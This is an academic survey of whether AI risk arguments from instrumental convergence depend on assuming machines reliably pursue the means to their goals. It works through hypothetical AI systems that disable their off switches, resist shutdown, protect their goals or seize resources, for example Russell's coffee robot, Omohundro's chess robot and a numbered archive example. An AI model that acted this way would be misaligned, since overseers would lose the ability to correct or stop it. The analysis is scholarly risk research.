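# Instrumental rationality as a premise of instrumental convergence arguments

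## The step from useful means to pursued means

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that sufficiently capable agents with very different goals would seek many of the same things as means, such as survival, resources, and protection against changes to their goals. Many arguments that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could be catastrophic rely on this thesis because it offers a way to predict what a machine will do without knowing its final goals. The prediction depends on the premise that the machine is instrumentally rational, meaning that it reliably takes the means to its ends. Some proponents state this premise, some include it in their definition of the machine, and many leave it out.

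A *final goal*, or end, is something an agent pursues for its own sake. A *convergent means* is something that helps with a wide range of final goals, such as staying switched on or gaining resources. For example, someone who wants to cure a disease and someone who wants to corner the tin market have different ends, but both need money. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, finds this idea in Kant's argument that we have a duty to help others because agents with limited powers will sometimes need help whatever they are trying to do. He also finds it in John Rawls's "primary goods", the things a person would want under any conception of a good life. Writers on AI have mostly drawn less comforting conclusions from the idea than Kant and Rawls did. In Stuart Russell's popular version, in *Scientific American*, a robot whose only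 instruction is to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, because it can't fetch coffee if it is switched off.

### Omohundro's drives and Bostrom's thesis

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper that appeared in conference proceedings in February 2008, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives". He meant by this tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. In a short talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he went through the argument in order. A system that can change its own software or hardware has a strong reason to improve itself, because an improvement pays off over its whole future. A botched change could alter its goals, however, and then its future self would work against what it wants now. So it has reason to model itself carefully and to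 get its goals clear, in the end as a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number for how desirable it is. It will then protect that function from tampering and itself from destruction. It will also acquire space, time, free energy and matter, since almost any goal goes better with more of them. (Omohundro also holds that such systems will make themselves more rational as they go, a claim that belongs to "Whether more capable systems will satisfy the principle".)

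Omohundro's running example is a chess robot. A later restatement, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), gives the robot a utility function that rewards only winning games against good players. If someone unplugs the robot, it can't play any more chess, so that future scores very low. A robot that maximizes expected utility chooses the act whose outcomes have the highest probability-weighted value, so it adopts the subgoal of preventing the unplugging. Its utility function has no penalty for harming the person who reaches for the plug. By 2013, Omohundro sorts the drives into four groups: self-protection, resource acquisition, efficiency and self-improvement.

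Omohundro told his audience that an intelligent system attempts to accomplish a goal by taking the actions "most likely to accomplish that goal". The robot's conduct follows from this definition. A machine that could identify the best action but did something else would not be an intelligent system in this sense.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the thesis its standard form and lists five convergent means:

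- Self-preservation: an agent with a goal that reaches into the future can usually do more for it by still being there.
- Goal-content integrity, meaning the preservation of one's final goals: an agent is likelier to promote its present goals later if it still has them.
- Cognitive enhancement: better reasoning tends to make for better decisions.
- Technological perfection, or more efficient ways of turning inputs into whatever the agent values.
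- Resource acquisition, which can serve almost any goal once the technology is mature.

He qualifies most of these. An agent might change its own goals so that others will trust its promises, stay ignorant when knowledge isn't worth what it takes to get, or leave distant resources alone because it has no easy way to reach them. He also dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and most people file their tax returns without feeling one.

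These qualifications concern what an agent has reason to do. In each case the agent would lose more than it gained by pursuing the means, so declining it is sensible. They do not cover an agent that sees that a means is worth pursuing and still does not pursue it. Bostrom allows for something like this when he grants, in a parenthesis, that even a superintelligent agent might lack full instrumental rationality in some domains, but he does not use the point in his discussion of the five means.

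### The inference inside the thesis

Bostrom states the thesis in one sentence. He claims that attaining certain things would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal, across many different goals and circumstances, "implying" that many intelligent agents will probably pursue those things. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) points out that the word "implying" joins two claims that one could accept or reject separately. The first, which he calls *Goal Realization*, is that certain means would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals. The second, *Goal Pursuit*, is that a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue those means.

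Thorstad collects recent definitions of instrumental convergence from Adam Bales and colleagues, Leonard Dung, and Richard Ngo and Bales, on which it means only that certain subgoals are useful for many final goals. These are harmless as definitions, but the worry about AI is that a machine would pursue survival, not just that survival would be useful to it. An argument that starts from such a definition therefore still needs to explain why a machine would pursue what is useful to it.

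Bostrom gives part of an argument for this step. He writes that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognize its true instrumental reasons, "and so act" in ways that make it more likely to achieve its goals. But recognizing a reason is a matter of what the agent believes, and acting on it is a further step. Bostrom connects the two largely by using "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality.

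In *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow also finds an inference in Bostrom's sentence, but divides it slightly differently. He separates the claim that power or resources would be valuable for a superintelligent agent *to have* from the claim that it would be rational for the agent *to pursue* them. Being a billionaire might well help Gallow get what he wants, but he won't try to become one, because he values the wealth less than the time it would take to get it, and he might fail anyway. Similarly, if an agent's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible, hoarding resources first would be irrational because it would delay the milk. When people talk loosely about what an AI "will be incentivised" to do, Gallow thinks they defend the easy claim, about having resources, and then use the hard one, about pursuing them.

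Thorstad and Gallow together distinguish three claims: that something would be useful to an agent, that it would be rational for the agent to pursue it once all the disadvantages are considered, and that the agent will pursue it. Gallow's billionaire example shows how an argument can fail between the first and the second. He gets from the second to the third by stipulating that his agent is ideally rational. Sharadin's reconstruction of Bostrom's argument does not establish the third claim either. Its premises are that an agent has an instrumental reason to do whatever promotes one of its goals, and that acquiring extreme levels of resources promotes almost any goal. It concludes that almost any superintelligent agent has an instrumental reason to acquire such resources. The argument is valid, though Sharadin disputes the second premise. But even if both premises are true, the agent's reason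 may be very weak, as Sharadin thinks likely, and the agent may not act on it.

### The argument premise by premise

Written out for a single system and a single convergent means, the argument runs as follows.

1. The means would raise the chance that a certain final goal comes about.
2. The system has that final goal.
3. The system believes that the means would help.
4. The system reliably takes the means that it believes its ends call for. (This is the *instrumental premise*.)
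5. Nothing else the system cares about outweighs the cost of pursuing the means.

Therefore the system will probably pursue the means.

Goal Pursuit is a claim about a wide range of agents, so deriving it requires premise 1 to hold for a wide range of final goals and the other four premises to hold for a wide range of systems. Goal Realization is the general form of premise 1 and does not support the other four.

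The instrumental premise is a factual claim about particular machines. It draws on a norm, the *instrumental principle*, which requires an agent to take the means it believes are necessary for its ends, or else to give up the end or the belief. A person can fully accept this norm and still doubt that a given machine complies with it.

Thorstad's best-known example bears on premise 5. He writes that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. His refusal is consistent with instrumental rationality, since his ends taken together do not call for robbing the bank. (Thorstad adds that catastrophe would require a stronger claim than Goal Pursuit, about how far agents would go, which is discussed in "What follows if the premise is granted in full".) He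 also notices the other gap, which is that many arguments from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit assume that artificial agents are well modelled as having and optimizing goals. He says this "may not be obvious" but leaves the challenge aside.

### An example with numbers

Suppose a system's only final goal is for an archive to be catalogued. If the system stays on, it has a 90% chance of finishing the catalogue. If its operator switches it off, there is a 10% chance that a colleague will finish the catalogue instead. The operator is about to switch it off, and the system can disable the switch without any risk of failure. The system correctly believes all of this. If a finished catalogue is worth 1 and an unfinished one is worth 0, disabling the switch has an expected value of 0.9 and leaving it alone has an expected value of 0.1.

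With the instrumental premise in place, the conclusion follows: the system disables the switch. Now take the premise away and change nothing else. The system has the same goal and the same beliefs. Asked about its situation, it might explain quite accurately that disabling the switch would raise the chance of success from 10% to 90%. It might then go on to the next catalogue entry and still be typing when the operator turns it off. The other four premises do not rule this out. Nor has the usefulness of staying on changed, since the difference is still 0.8, so Goal Realization is as true of this system as of the other. What has gone is the ground for predicting that it will resist. (It might resist all the same, out of some habit left by its training, but then the prediction would need a different argument.)

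A system can be more or less reliable in taking the means it believes its ends call for. Let *r* be the probability that it takes such a means, and suppose that it otherwise lets the operator proceed. It then disables the switch with probability *r* and finishes the catalogue with probability 0.1 + 0.8*r*, which is 90% at *r* = 1, 50% at *r* = 0.5, and 18% at *r* = 0.1. A single system at *r* = 0.1 will most likely leave its switch alone. But if ten such systems each face a shutdown, and their lapses are independent, the chance that at least one disables its switch is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. How reliable a system has to be for the argument to matter thus depends on how many chances it gets and how much harm one success would do.

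Suppose next that the system also cares about obeying its operator, so that trying to disable the switch reduces the value of the outcome by *c* on the same scale. The attempt succeeds with probability *q*, and a failed attempt leaves the chance of a finished catalogue at 10%. The attempt is now worth making only if 0.8*q* is greater than *c*. If *c* is 0.5, a perfectly rational system tries to disable the switch when it is certain to succeed, since 0.8 exceeds 0.5, but not when it has a 50% chance of success, since 0.4 is less than 0.5. This illustrates Gallow's point about the downsides of pursuing a means. It also makes the instrumental premise harder to test by watching what machines do, because a system that accepts shutdown may be failing to take the means to its ends, or it may be taking them while its ends include obedience.

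### Where the premise appears in the open

Some authors state the premise explicitly. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney says that even in complete ignorance of an agent's final goals, we can predict something about its instrumental goals if we can predict that it will be minimally instrumentally rational. For his formal results he makes a much stronger assumption, that the agent maximizes expected utility, which he calls "undeniably a substantive assumption." He treats it as specifying what instrumental rationality is. It doesn't restrict the agent's final goals, because an expected utility maximizer can rank outcomes in any way at all. Much of the dispute about how strong the premise must be concerns the range between minimal instrumental rationality and expected utility maximization.

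Joseph Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, builds the premise into his description of the systems he discusses. They engage in "agentic planning", which means that they make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives, using models of the world. They also have "strategic awareness", which means that these models are good enough to represent the effects of gaining or keeping power over people. Carlsmith says he chose these conditions to pick out the sort of cognition that makes arguments about the usefulness of power relevant to behaviour. He does not require expected utility maximization, or planning in every circumstance, and he leaves open what happens inside the machine as long as it is close enough to planning to justify the same predictions. The words "believes" and "goal" in the five premises can be read in the same modest way. In his view, the conditions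 exclude a language model that writes an excellent business plan on request if it is only producing a plan and not choosing its outputs to promote objectives of its own.

Even for systems that meet these conditions, Carlsmith treats instrumental convergence as an empirical claim with conceivable exceptions. He imagines an AI in charge of an electrical grid that plans strategically to send power only to town A, against its designers' wishes, but never considers seeking power for itself. Training might produce such a system, since it would presumably select against visible power-seeking. Carlsmith doubts that this would be easy, because the system's planning would have to keep skipping over a useful option that its model of the world puts it in a position to see. This strikes him as "a delicate dance". It is unclear which of the five premises fails in this case. Premise 3 is false of the system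 if it never forms the belief that power would help, and the instrumental premise is false of it if it has the belief but its planning passes over it.

"How much rationality the power-seeking theorems need" returns to premise 1 and covers attempts to prove mathematically that power is useful for most goals. "Whether models act on the outcomes they say they prefer" covers whether current language models have anything like the goals in premise 2, and whether those goals guide what they do. "Whether model agents act on what they know" covers the beliefs in premise 3 and the step from belief to action. "What follows if the premise is granted in full" covers premise 5. All of these sections involve the instrumental premise, and "What the instrumental principle requires of an agent" gives the exact forms of the norm behind it.

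Two questions about that premise remain open. One is whether the conclusion follows only if a machine is close to perfectly rational, or whether a modest and patchy tendency to take useful means is enough. The other is what the evidence about current models shows. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), a benchmark that gives language-model agents realistic tasks with a useful shortcut that breaks the rules, found that the agents rarely took the shortcut overall, and that making it more useful or indispensable to the task affected their behavior more than raising the stakes did. The sensitivity to usefulness is some sign of means-end reasoning. It is harder to interpret how rarely they took the shortcut, because this fits both a model that often fails to take useful means and one that takes them reliably but has following the rules as one of its goals.

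## What the instrumental principle requires of an agent

A model that passes up a useful shortcut breaches the instrumental principle only if it has the end that the shortcut serves, and even then only on some versions of the principle. The philosopher John Broome gives an example of a breach. A man knows that his hotel is on fire and that he will escape only if he intends to climb out of the window. He intends to live, but he sits on the windowsill and sings until the fire reaches him. His beliefs about the facts are correct, but his end, his belief and his other intentions don't fit together. Niko Kolodny and John Brunero, who discuss the case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), call this instrumental incoherence. They distinguish it from the question of what a person has reason to do. A madman who wants a nuclear war and presses the button that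 he knows will start one is coherent, though he presumably ought not to press it. Convergence arguments rely on coherence in this sense, because they concern machines whose goals may be as bad as the madman's.

### Necessary means

The most widely accepted version of the principle covers only necessary means. As Kolodny and Brunero state it, an agent violates it if she intends to do something, believes that she will do it only if she now intends a certain means, and does not intend that means. Each condition is there to avoid a counterexample. Someone who intends to go to Alaska and believes that a flight would get her there need not intend to fly, because she may plan to go by sea. A dentist who believes that pulling a tooth will cause pain need not intend to cause it, because the tooth will come out either way. And a new doctoral student need not yet intend to file paperwork that is due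 in five years. Kolodny and Brunero note that these conditions may make opportunities for incoherence very rare.

The principle also concerns what an agent intends, not what it would merely like. In Kolodny and Brunero's example, a person wants a BMW but has no intention of taking the sort of job that would pay for one, and this does not make him irrational. This version of the principle therefore doesn't apply to a machine that would rank an outcome highly if asked but has not adopted it as an end.

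How much of the convergence argument survives on this version? Survival is the best candidate for a necessary means. Russell's coffee robot has to stay switched on if its end is to fetch the coffee itself. If its end is only that coffee should arrive, somebody else might bring it. The archive system of the previous section believed that a colleague might finish the catalogue without it, so it could let its operator switch it off without violating the necessary-means principle. (Kolodny and Brunero use "end" for an action of the agent's own. Writers on AI usually have in mind a state of the world, which several agents could bring about, and this makes necessary means scarcer still.)

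Extra resources are less often necessary for a goal than survival is. Suppose that taking over a second server would raise the archive system's chance of finishing from 90% to 95%. The server would help, but the system can very probably finish without it. Money, computing power and influence will likewise be helpful but unnecessary for a wide range of goals. Thorstad's wording of Goal Realization accordingly requires only that a means be helpful. An argument that starts from such means needs a principle that covers them even when they are not necessary.

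### Helpful means and best means

Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, proposes a principle that covers helpful means. Someone with an undefeated reason to do something has reason to carry out any one, but only one, of the available plans that would make it possible. A person with such a reason to be in Oxford has reason to drive, take the train or get a lift from a friend. This principle gives little help in predicting what a machine will do, because any adequate plan satisfies it. If a system can achieve its goal with or without a second server, it can comply by choosing the plan without one. Raz's reasons also come from the value of the thing to be done, whether or not the agent has adopted it as an end. A mother who cares only for her career still has reason to buy food for her child, and a would-be murderer gains no reason to buy poison by deciding to kill. But Raz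 agrees that people with worthless ends who fail to take the means to them are irrational in the same way as people with good ends who do so. This judgement about irrationality is the part of his account that applies to machines with arbitrary goals.

Decision theory supplies the demanding version, on which the agent must take the act with the highest expected utility. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets out the comparison formally. Let *h* be the history so far, and let *U* assign a value to each whole course of events. The value of a plan π is then

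V(π | *h*) = E[*U* | *h*],

the average of *U* over the courses of events that might follow if the agent carried out the plan, weighted by their probabilities in the agent's model of the world. Take two plans that begin with different acts, *a* and *b*, and continue by the same rule. The agent should favour *a* over *b* if the first plan has the higher value, once it has counted the costs of both. This shows only that *a* beats *b*, and some third act might beat them both.

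Before counting any downsides, taking the second server has an expected utility of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for leaving it. The agent must take the server if there are no downsides, and must leave it if they would lower expected utility by more than 0.05. Expected utility maximization thus requires an agent to take even small advantages whenever they outweigh the downsides of getting them, which is much of why the argument applies so widely.

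A third version lies between the two. If an agent prefers outcome A to outcome B, and believes that one act would lead to A and another to B, it takes the act that leads to A, provided that the acts do not differ in anything else it cares about. This version does not require numerical utilities or settled intentions. It is also the easiest to test on a language model, since an experimenter can find out which outcomes the model prefers and then see whether it acts to get them. When the outcomes are uncertain, the agent must also prefer a higher chance of the better outcome to a lower one. For a system with a single goal that it either achieves or does not, and with means that have no drawbacks for it, this addition yields the same choices as expected utility maximization, such as disabling the switch or taking the server. Expected utility theory becomes necessary when the agent has to weigh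 several goals against each other, or a goal against the drawbacks of pursuing it.

### Coherent preferences and coherent action

Discussions of rational machines often begin with the conditions under which an agent can be described as maximizing expected utility. This description is possible if the agent's preferences meet the four classical axioms, which *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) lists. The agent can compare any two gambles (completeness), and its preferences contain no cycles (transitivity). For any three gambles ranked by preference, the agent is indifferent between the middle one and some mixture of the best and the worst (continuity). Its preference between two gambles depends only on the respects in which they differ (independence).

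These are conditions of *preference coherence*, which concern how an agent's preferences fit together, whereas the instrumental principle concerns how its actions fit its ends. An agent can satisfy either one while violating the other. In an experiment that the philosopher Brian Kim describes, students chose between a job with a salary of $31,500 and 15 days of vacation and one with $36,500 and 5 days. Most took the higher salary. The students also had to say what salary would make a job with 5 days exactly as good as the first one, and most named a figure above $36,500, which implies that they preferred the first job. Their preferences were incoherent across the two tasks, but within each task they may have answered exactly as their preference at the time required. In *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality*, Kim concludes that the demands of instrumental rationality are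 local, relative to the goal at hand, and that agents satisfy them to varying degrees. He thinks that a demand for coherence across every possible decision could not apply to people, because nobody can grasp complete descriptions of the ways the world might be.

An agent can also have consistent preferences without acting on them. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, report on language models that rank outcomes consistently but write no better when a favoured outcome depends on the quality of their writing (see "Whether models act on the outcomes they say they prefer"). By contrast, *Incoherent Values?* (2026) reports that models chose firmly between pairs of options, but their choices did not form a consistent order. Even a test of whether models value things as means can measure only their preferences. *Utility Engineering* (2025) checked whether models'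 ratings of starting states matched the states' chances of leading to good final ones, so a model could pass by rating states sensibly without acting on those ratings.

The instrumental premise concerns the step from preference to action. Preference coherence matters to it indirectly, because an agent with circular preferences has no clear end for its actions to serve.

### Giving up the end

Suppose that a ruler intends to stay in power and believes that he will do so only if he intends to kill his rival. Under a *narrow-scope* principle, he is required to intend the killing because he has this end and this belief. A *wide-scope* principle requires him only to avoid having the end and the belief without intending the killing, so he can comply by intending the killing, dropping the belief, or giving up his intention to stay in power. Broome and others prefer the wide-scope form because the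 narrow one appears to let people create obligations for themselves by adopting bad ends. Rippon's *In Defense of the Wide-Scope Instrumental Principle* (2011) opens with the same worry, that intentions would automatically give people reasons to take certain means, however they came to have those intentions.

*Problems for Wide-Scoping*, a supplement to Kolodny and Brunero's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, reports the objection that the wide form treats all three ways of satisfying the requirement as equal. Giving up a well-founded belief because its implications are unwelcome seems less rational than giving up the end, and giving up the end seems more like escaping the requirement than meeting it.

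For convergence arguments the wide form opens a gap. If the archive system learns that its operator is about to switch it off, and responds by ceasing to care about the catalogue, it complies in full. To predict that it will resist, one must add that its goal will stay in place. Bostrom's claim that agents protect their goals would fill the gap if it were secure, but *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes it on the ground that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take a means to it. ("What follows if the premise is granted in full" returns to this dispute.)

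Training might instead produce a system that cannot revise its goals. *Problems for Wide-Scoping* considers a ruler in that condition, who can change neither his end nor his belief, so he can comply with the principle only by intending the killing. Philosophers treat this result as a problem for the claim that people always ought to be coherent. For a machine in the same position, the wide and narrow forms of the principle lead to the same prediction, that it will intend the means to its goal, which is dangerous if the goal is bad.

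### A norm and a disposition

Much of the philosophical literature asks whether agents have any reason to conform to the instrumental principle, not whether they are disposed to. Raz suggests that incoherence may only be a sign that an agent's rational capacities are working badly on that occasion, much as a misperception is a sign of poor eyesight. Christine Korsgaard argues in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* that nothing can require us to take the means to our ends unless other norms direct us to adopt certain ends. If she is right, a machine with an arbitrary goal may be under no requirement to pursue it, but may pursue it anyway. The instrumental premise is about what agents are disposed to do, so it doesn't depend on how these disputes are resolved.

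A variation on a puzzle by Lewis Carroll shows why the disposition must be more than acceptance of the norm. Carroll's Tortoise accepts the premises of an argument but refuses to draw the conclusion. Achilles adds the premise that if the others are true, the conclusion must be true. The Tortoise accepts this too and still refuses to draw the conclusion. Kolodny and Brunero describe an agent who similarly has ends but never intends the means to them. Giving him the additional end of being instrumentally rational would not help, because he would not take the means to that end either. A language model that can recite the principle, or that lists "pursue my goals effectively" among its goals, may likewise fail to take the means to its ends.

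### Four cases that look like violations

An agent that fails to do what would serve its end may still satisfy the principle, for example when it has a false belief about the means. A woman who wants a gin and tonic might pour petrol into her glass because she believes the bottle holds gin. Her action still fits her end and her belief. David Hume located the fault in such cases in the belief, never in the choice of means. Broome's hotel guest is a difficulty for this view because all his beliefs are true. A system that leaves its off switch alone because it thinks the switch controls the lights is like the woman with the petrol, and correct information would change what it does.

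The agent may also lack the skill to achieve its end. Kant's statement of the principle covers only means within the agent's power. A goalkeeper who dives for a penalty and misses has done what he thought would work, and so has a system that tries to disable its off switch but gets the command wrong. *Two Tales of AI Takeover*, a sceptical essay on forecasts of AI catastrophe, distinguishes being directed towards an end from being able to get round obstacles to it. A cactus serves its own survival by growing spines, but it will keep growing them in a greenhouse where nothing threatens to eat it. An experiment that counts only successes will miss systems that pursue an outcome but fail to achieve it.

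In other cases the agent rejects the means because of its drawbacks. If a flight to Alaska costs more than the job there would pay, it makes sense not to fly. If the flight is the only way to get there, it makes sense to give up the job, which the wide-scope form permits. Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank is another example. A machine's failure to protect its present preferences would be one too if, as *Two Tales of AI Takeover* allows, protecting them would help it get something it wants but would not be best in light of everything it values.

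The last case concerns agents whose goals are partly about their own conduct. The same essay describes a sprinter who wants the gold medal but would not poison the other runners even if he could get away with it. It may be more accurate to say that he wants to win by running, and so would not get what he wanted by using poison, than to treat his scruple as a very large penalty. Expected utility theory allows this, since *U* assigns values to whole courses of events, including what the agent does. Similarly, a system might have the goal of cataloguing the archive in the way its operator wants. Disabling the switch would not serve that goal, however many entries the system then completed.

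All four agents can look from the outside like the man on the windowsill, but varying the circumstances helps to separate them. An agent that rejected a means because it required too much sacrifice will take it once the reward is large enough. A larger medal will not lead the sprinter to poison anyone, and it will not change the behavior of an agent that does not act on its ends. But the sprinter will train every morning, because his goal allows it. The strongest evidence of a violation would therefore come from an agent that has shown in other ways that it has the end, knows of a permitted means that it could take with little sacrifice, and still does not take it.

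### Failing to act for an end and not having it

That last condition, that the agent has shown that it has the end, can be hard to meet. If the man on the windowsill had never stepped out of the way of a car, eaten when hungry, or done anything else to stay alive, one might doubt that he intended to live, even if he said so. The same doubt arises about a machine that reports a preference for some outcome but never does anything to bring it about. The *attribution problem* is the difficulty of telling whether such an agent has the end and violates the principle or does not have the end at all.

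*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *irrational* systems, which break norms that apply to them, from *arational* systems, to which the norms do not apply. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational, while a toaster is arational. The paper argues that norms of coherence for beliefs apply to some language models but not to others. Training a model only to predict text gives its internal states the function of matching the text, whereas further training that rewards truthfulness can give them the function of being true, which beliefs require. The paper leaves intentions and desires for later work. On a parallel view of ends, a model could violate the instrumental principle only if something in it had the function of an end.

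Some accounts of the mind build part of the principle into the idea of having an end. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) quotes the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who defines believing something as being disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if that belief, together with one's others, were true. On the matching definition of desire, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. On this view, an agent can sometimes fail to act on a desire, because dispositions allow for lapses, but an agent that would not act for an outcome in any circumstances does not desire it.

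*Interpretivists* reach the same conclusion for a different reason. They hold, roughly, that an agent has the beliefs and desires that the best interpretation of it would assign. Donald Davidson's interpreter works these out from behaviour, and Daniel Dennett describes taking an "intentional stance" towards a system to understand it. The interpreter must assume that the agent is largely rational, because otherwise the behaviour would not constrain the interpretation. If any amount of failure is allowed, one can say that the man on the windowsill has any desire at all, such as to live or to die, and is very bad at pursuing it.

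*Two Tales of AI Takeover* uses a rat to show how attributing a goal can improve predictions. The rat has learned to walk three steps to a lever and press it when a note sounds. If someone moves the lever six steps away, an observer who thinks the rat is trying to get food expects it to walk six steps and press the lever, while an observer who has only recorded its movements expects it to walk three steps and press at empty air. If the rat walks six steps, attributing the goal gave the better prediction. But suppose the rat stays still whenever the note sounds, wherever the lever is and however hungry it gets. Saying that it wants the food but always fails to act predicts nothing more than saying that it sits still, so the observer stops attributing the goal. In *Do LLMs have desires*, a post about the experiments in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Ackerman similarly suggests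 that the models' rankings are not desires of the motivating kind that people have.

Korsgaard is not an interpretivist, but she says something close to this about people. She argues that if I always let timidity, idleness or depression derail me, I never really will an end. It is harder to say how much someone can fail to pursue an end and still have it. Stephen Finlay, in *Against All Reason?*, holds that a satisfactory instrumental norm must be one that agents can violate but can reasonably be expected to meet, and that no interpretation of the norm satisfies both conditions. Not everyone accepts this dilemma, and the hotel guest looks like a counterexample. He has presumably done many other things to stay alive, so we can say that he intends to live and still count this evening as a failure to act on that intention.

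A system can also arguably have an end on which it never acts. David Lewis's interpreter, as David Chalmers explains in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), starts from all the physical facts about a system, and these can include evidence about its internal mechanisms. Suppose researchers found that the archive system represented the finished catalogue and used that representation to rank its plans, but that a separate fault kept the best plan from ever reaching the output. By attributing the end to the system, they could predict something they could not have predicted from its past behaviour, that repairing the fault would set it to work on the catalogue. Whether current models are like this is unsettled. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) argues that language models have robust internal representations, but leaves open whether they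 have robust dispositions to act. Datteri (2026) also sees no reason to deny that laypeople sometimes attribute mental states to a robot while believing that it can act irrationally. But this concerns how people talk, and an interpretivist can reply that some of this talk is mistaken.

The interpretivist thinks an inert system lacks the final goal, so premise 2 is false, while the opponent thinks the instrumental premise is false. Both expect the system as it stands to do nothing, but they disagree about what would happen if someone made it better at acting on its ends, because it would then begin to pursue the goal only if it already had it. A proponent of the convergence argument also can't secure the instrumental premise by definition. If having a final goal includes being disposed to take the means to it, the premise is true or nearly true of any system with goals, but showing that a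 given machine has goals then takes much more evidence.

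## What follows if the premise is granted in full

If the instrumental premise is granted in full, a machine has final goals and always takes the means they call for. Several philosophers start from this assumption and still reject large parts of the convergence thesis. They mainly doubt that the supposedly convergent means help with most goals, or that an agent would judge their benefits to outweigh their drawbacks.

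### Desires drawn at random

Gallow asks what ideal rationality alone can tell us about an agent whose desires we do not know. He starts from Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which says that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If this is true, Gallow reasons, then unless someone designs an agent's desires with care, we should treat them as a random sample from all the desires there could be. (He thinks it fair to doubt this, because training a system for a task may make it likelier to want to do that task, but he grants it for the sake of argument.)

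His model starts with a finite list of the ways things could turn out, which he calls worlds. A function D gives each world W a number, which is higher the better that world satisfies the agent's desires. The agent maximizes expected utility, which for an act A is

EU(A) = Σ P_A(W) · D(W),

where P_A(W) is the probability of W supposing that the agent performs A. Random sampling means that we expect every world to satisfy the agent to the same degree, and that a value above this average is as likely as one the same distance below it. It also means that learning how much the agent values some worlds tells us nothing about how much it values the others.

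Under Gallow's modest test, an act is a convergent means if an agent with random desires has a better than 1-in-*n* chance of choosing it from a menu of *n* acts. When the agent makes a single choice between two acts, such as seizing a power station and tending a garden, neither passes. The difference between their expected utilities is a weighted sum of independent quantities, each as likely to fall above the average as below it, so the difference is as likely to be positive as negative.

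This result also limits how likely any one act is to be chosen when there are more than two. To be chosen, an act must beat every rival, and it beats any given rival only half the time, so no act in a one-off decision can have more than an even chance. Gallow also proves that with n acts, each has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance, which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. His proof assumes what he calls a *grand world* decision, in which the description of each world includes which act the agent performed, so no two acts can lead to the same world. He thinks real agents face decisions of this sort. For example, an agent that loves calculating digits of pi might dislike interrupting its calculations to disempower humanity, so a model that left out the interruption could omit something the agent cares about.

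Between these limits, the agent is more likely to choose acts with predictable results. An act certain to lead to one world is as good as that world, which may be very good or very bad. The expected utility of an act that could lead to many worlds is an average of their values, so it is usually near the middle. Among three or more acts, those whose expected utility is more spread out are more likely to be the best, and also more likely to be the worst. If the values follow a normal distribution, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to √(Σ P_A(W)²). Suppose one act leads to a single world and two others could each lead to any of four worlds with equal probability. The first act's expected utility is then twice as spread out as the others', and the agent chooses it about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30% of the time. Gallow's own example gives similar figures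 of 38%, 33% and 29%.

This bias is hard to connect with Bostrom's list. An agent that improves its own mind may leave more to chance, because it cannot foresee what it will choose afterwards. The future may also be less predictable if a disruptive agent survives than if it is destroyed. Moreover, a choice can be more likely than another and still be unlikely. Gallow points out that people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but are unlikely to pick either.

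### A choice about keeping one's desires

The point of resources and survival is to put an agent in a better position later, so one-off decisions may seem the wrong place to look for convergence. Gallow's results change when he turns to decisions made in stages. In his simplest tree, an agent first keeps or changes its present desires, then takes one of two prizes, *a* or *b*. If it changed its desires, it would prefer *a*. Since the agent may also care what its desires are, there are four worlds to value: keep and get *a*, keep and get *b*, change and get *a*, change and get *b*. The agent cannot reach the last, because it would take *a* after changing. Changing therefore leads to one world for sure, while keeping lets the agent choose the better of two.

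Suppose the agent values "keep, *a*" at 3, "keep, *b*" at 7 and "change, *a*" at 5. It keeps its desires and takes *b*. If the values of "keep, *b*" and "change, *a*" were swapped, it would change its desires. Gallow concludes that the chance of keeping them is more than 50%. If all the values come from the same distribution, each of the three reachable worlds is equally likely to be the best. The agent keeps its desires in two of them, so the chance is 2/3. With ten prizes instead of two, it would be 10/11, or about 91%.

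The same reasoning favours choices that lead to more choices. In *Take or Wait*, an agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait and see tomorrow's. If there are five prizes and nothing else distinguishes the outcomes, the agent waits on the first day with probability 4/5, because four of the five prizes come later.

Gallow reaches this result on two rival theories of how a rational agent plans. A *sophisticated* agent works out what its later self will want to do and decides with that in mind. A *resolute* agent picks the best complete plan and sticks to it, even if a departure would later have higher expected utility. The theories disagree in other cases, so granting that a machine is perfectly rational does not settle what it will do in them. One such case involves an agent that wants only paperclips and judges an act by how glad it would be to learn that it had chosen it.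 A flawless predictor has given this agent 100 paperclips if and only if it predicted that the agent would hand one over at the end of the game. At the start, the agent can give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction. The sophisticated agent knows that it would refuse to hand one over once it knew the prediction, and that the predictor would have foreseen this and given it nothing. It therefore gives up the 90, later hands over one more, and ends up with 9. The resolute agent gives up nothing at the start, hands over one at the end, and has 99.

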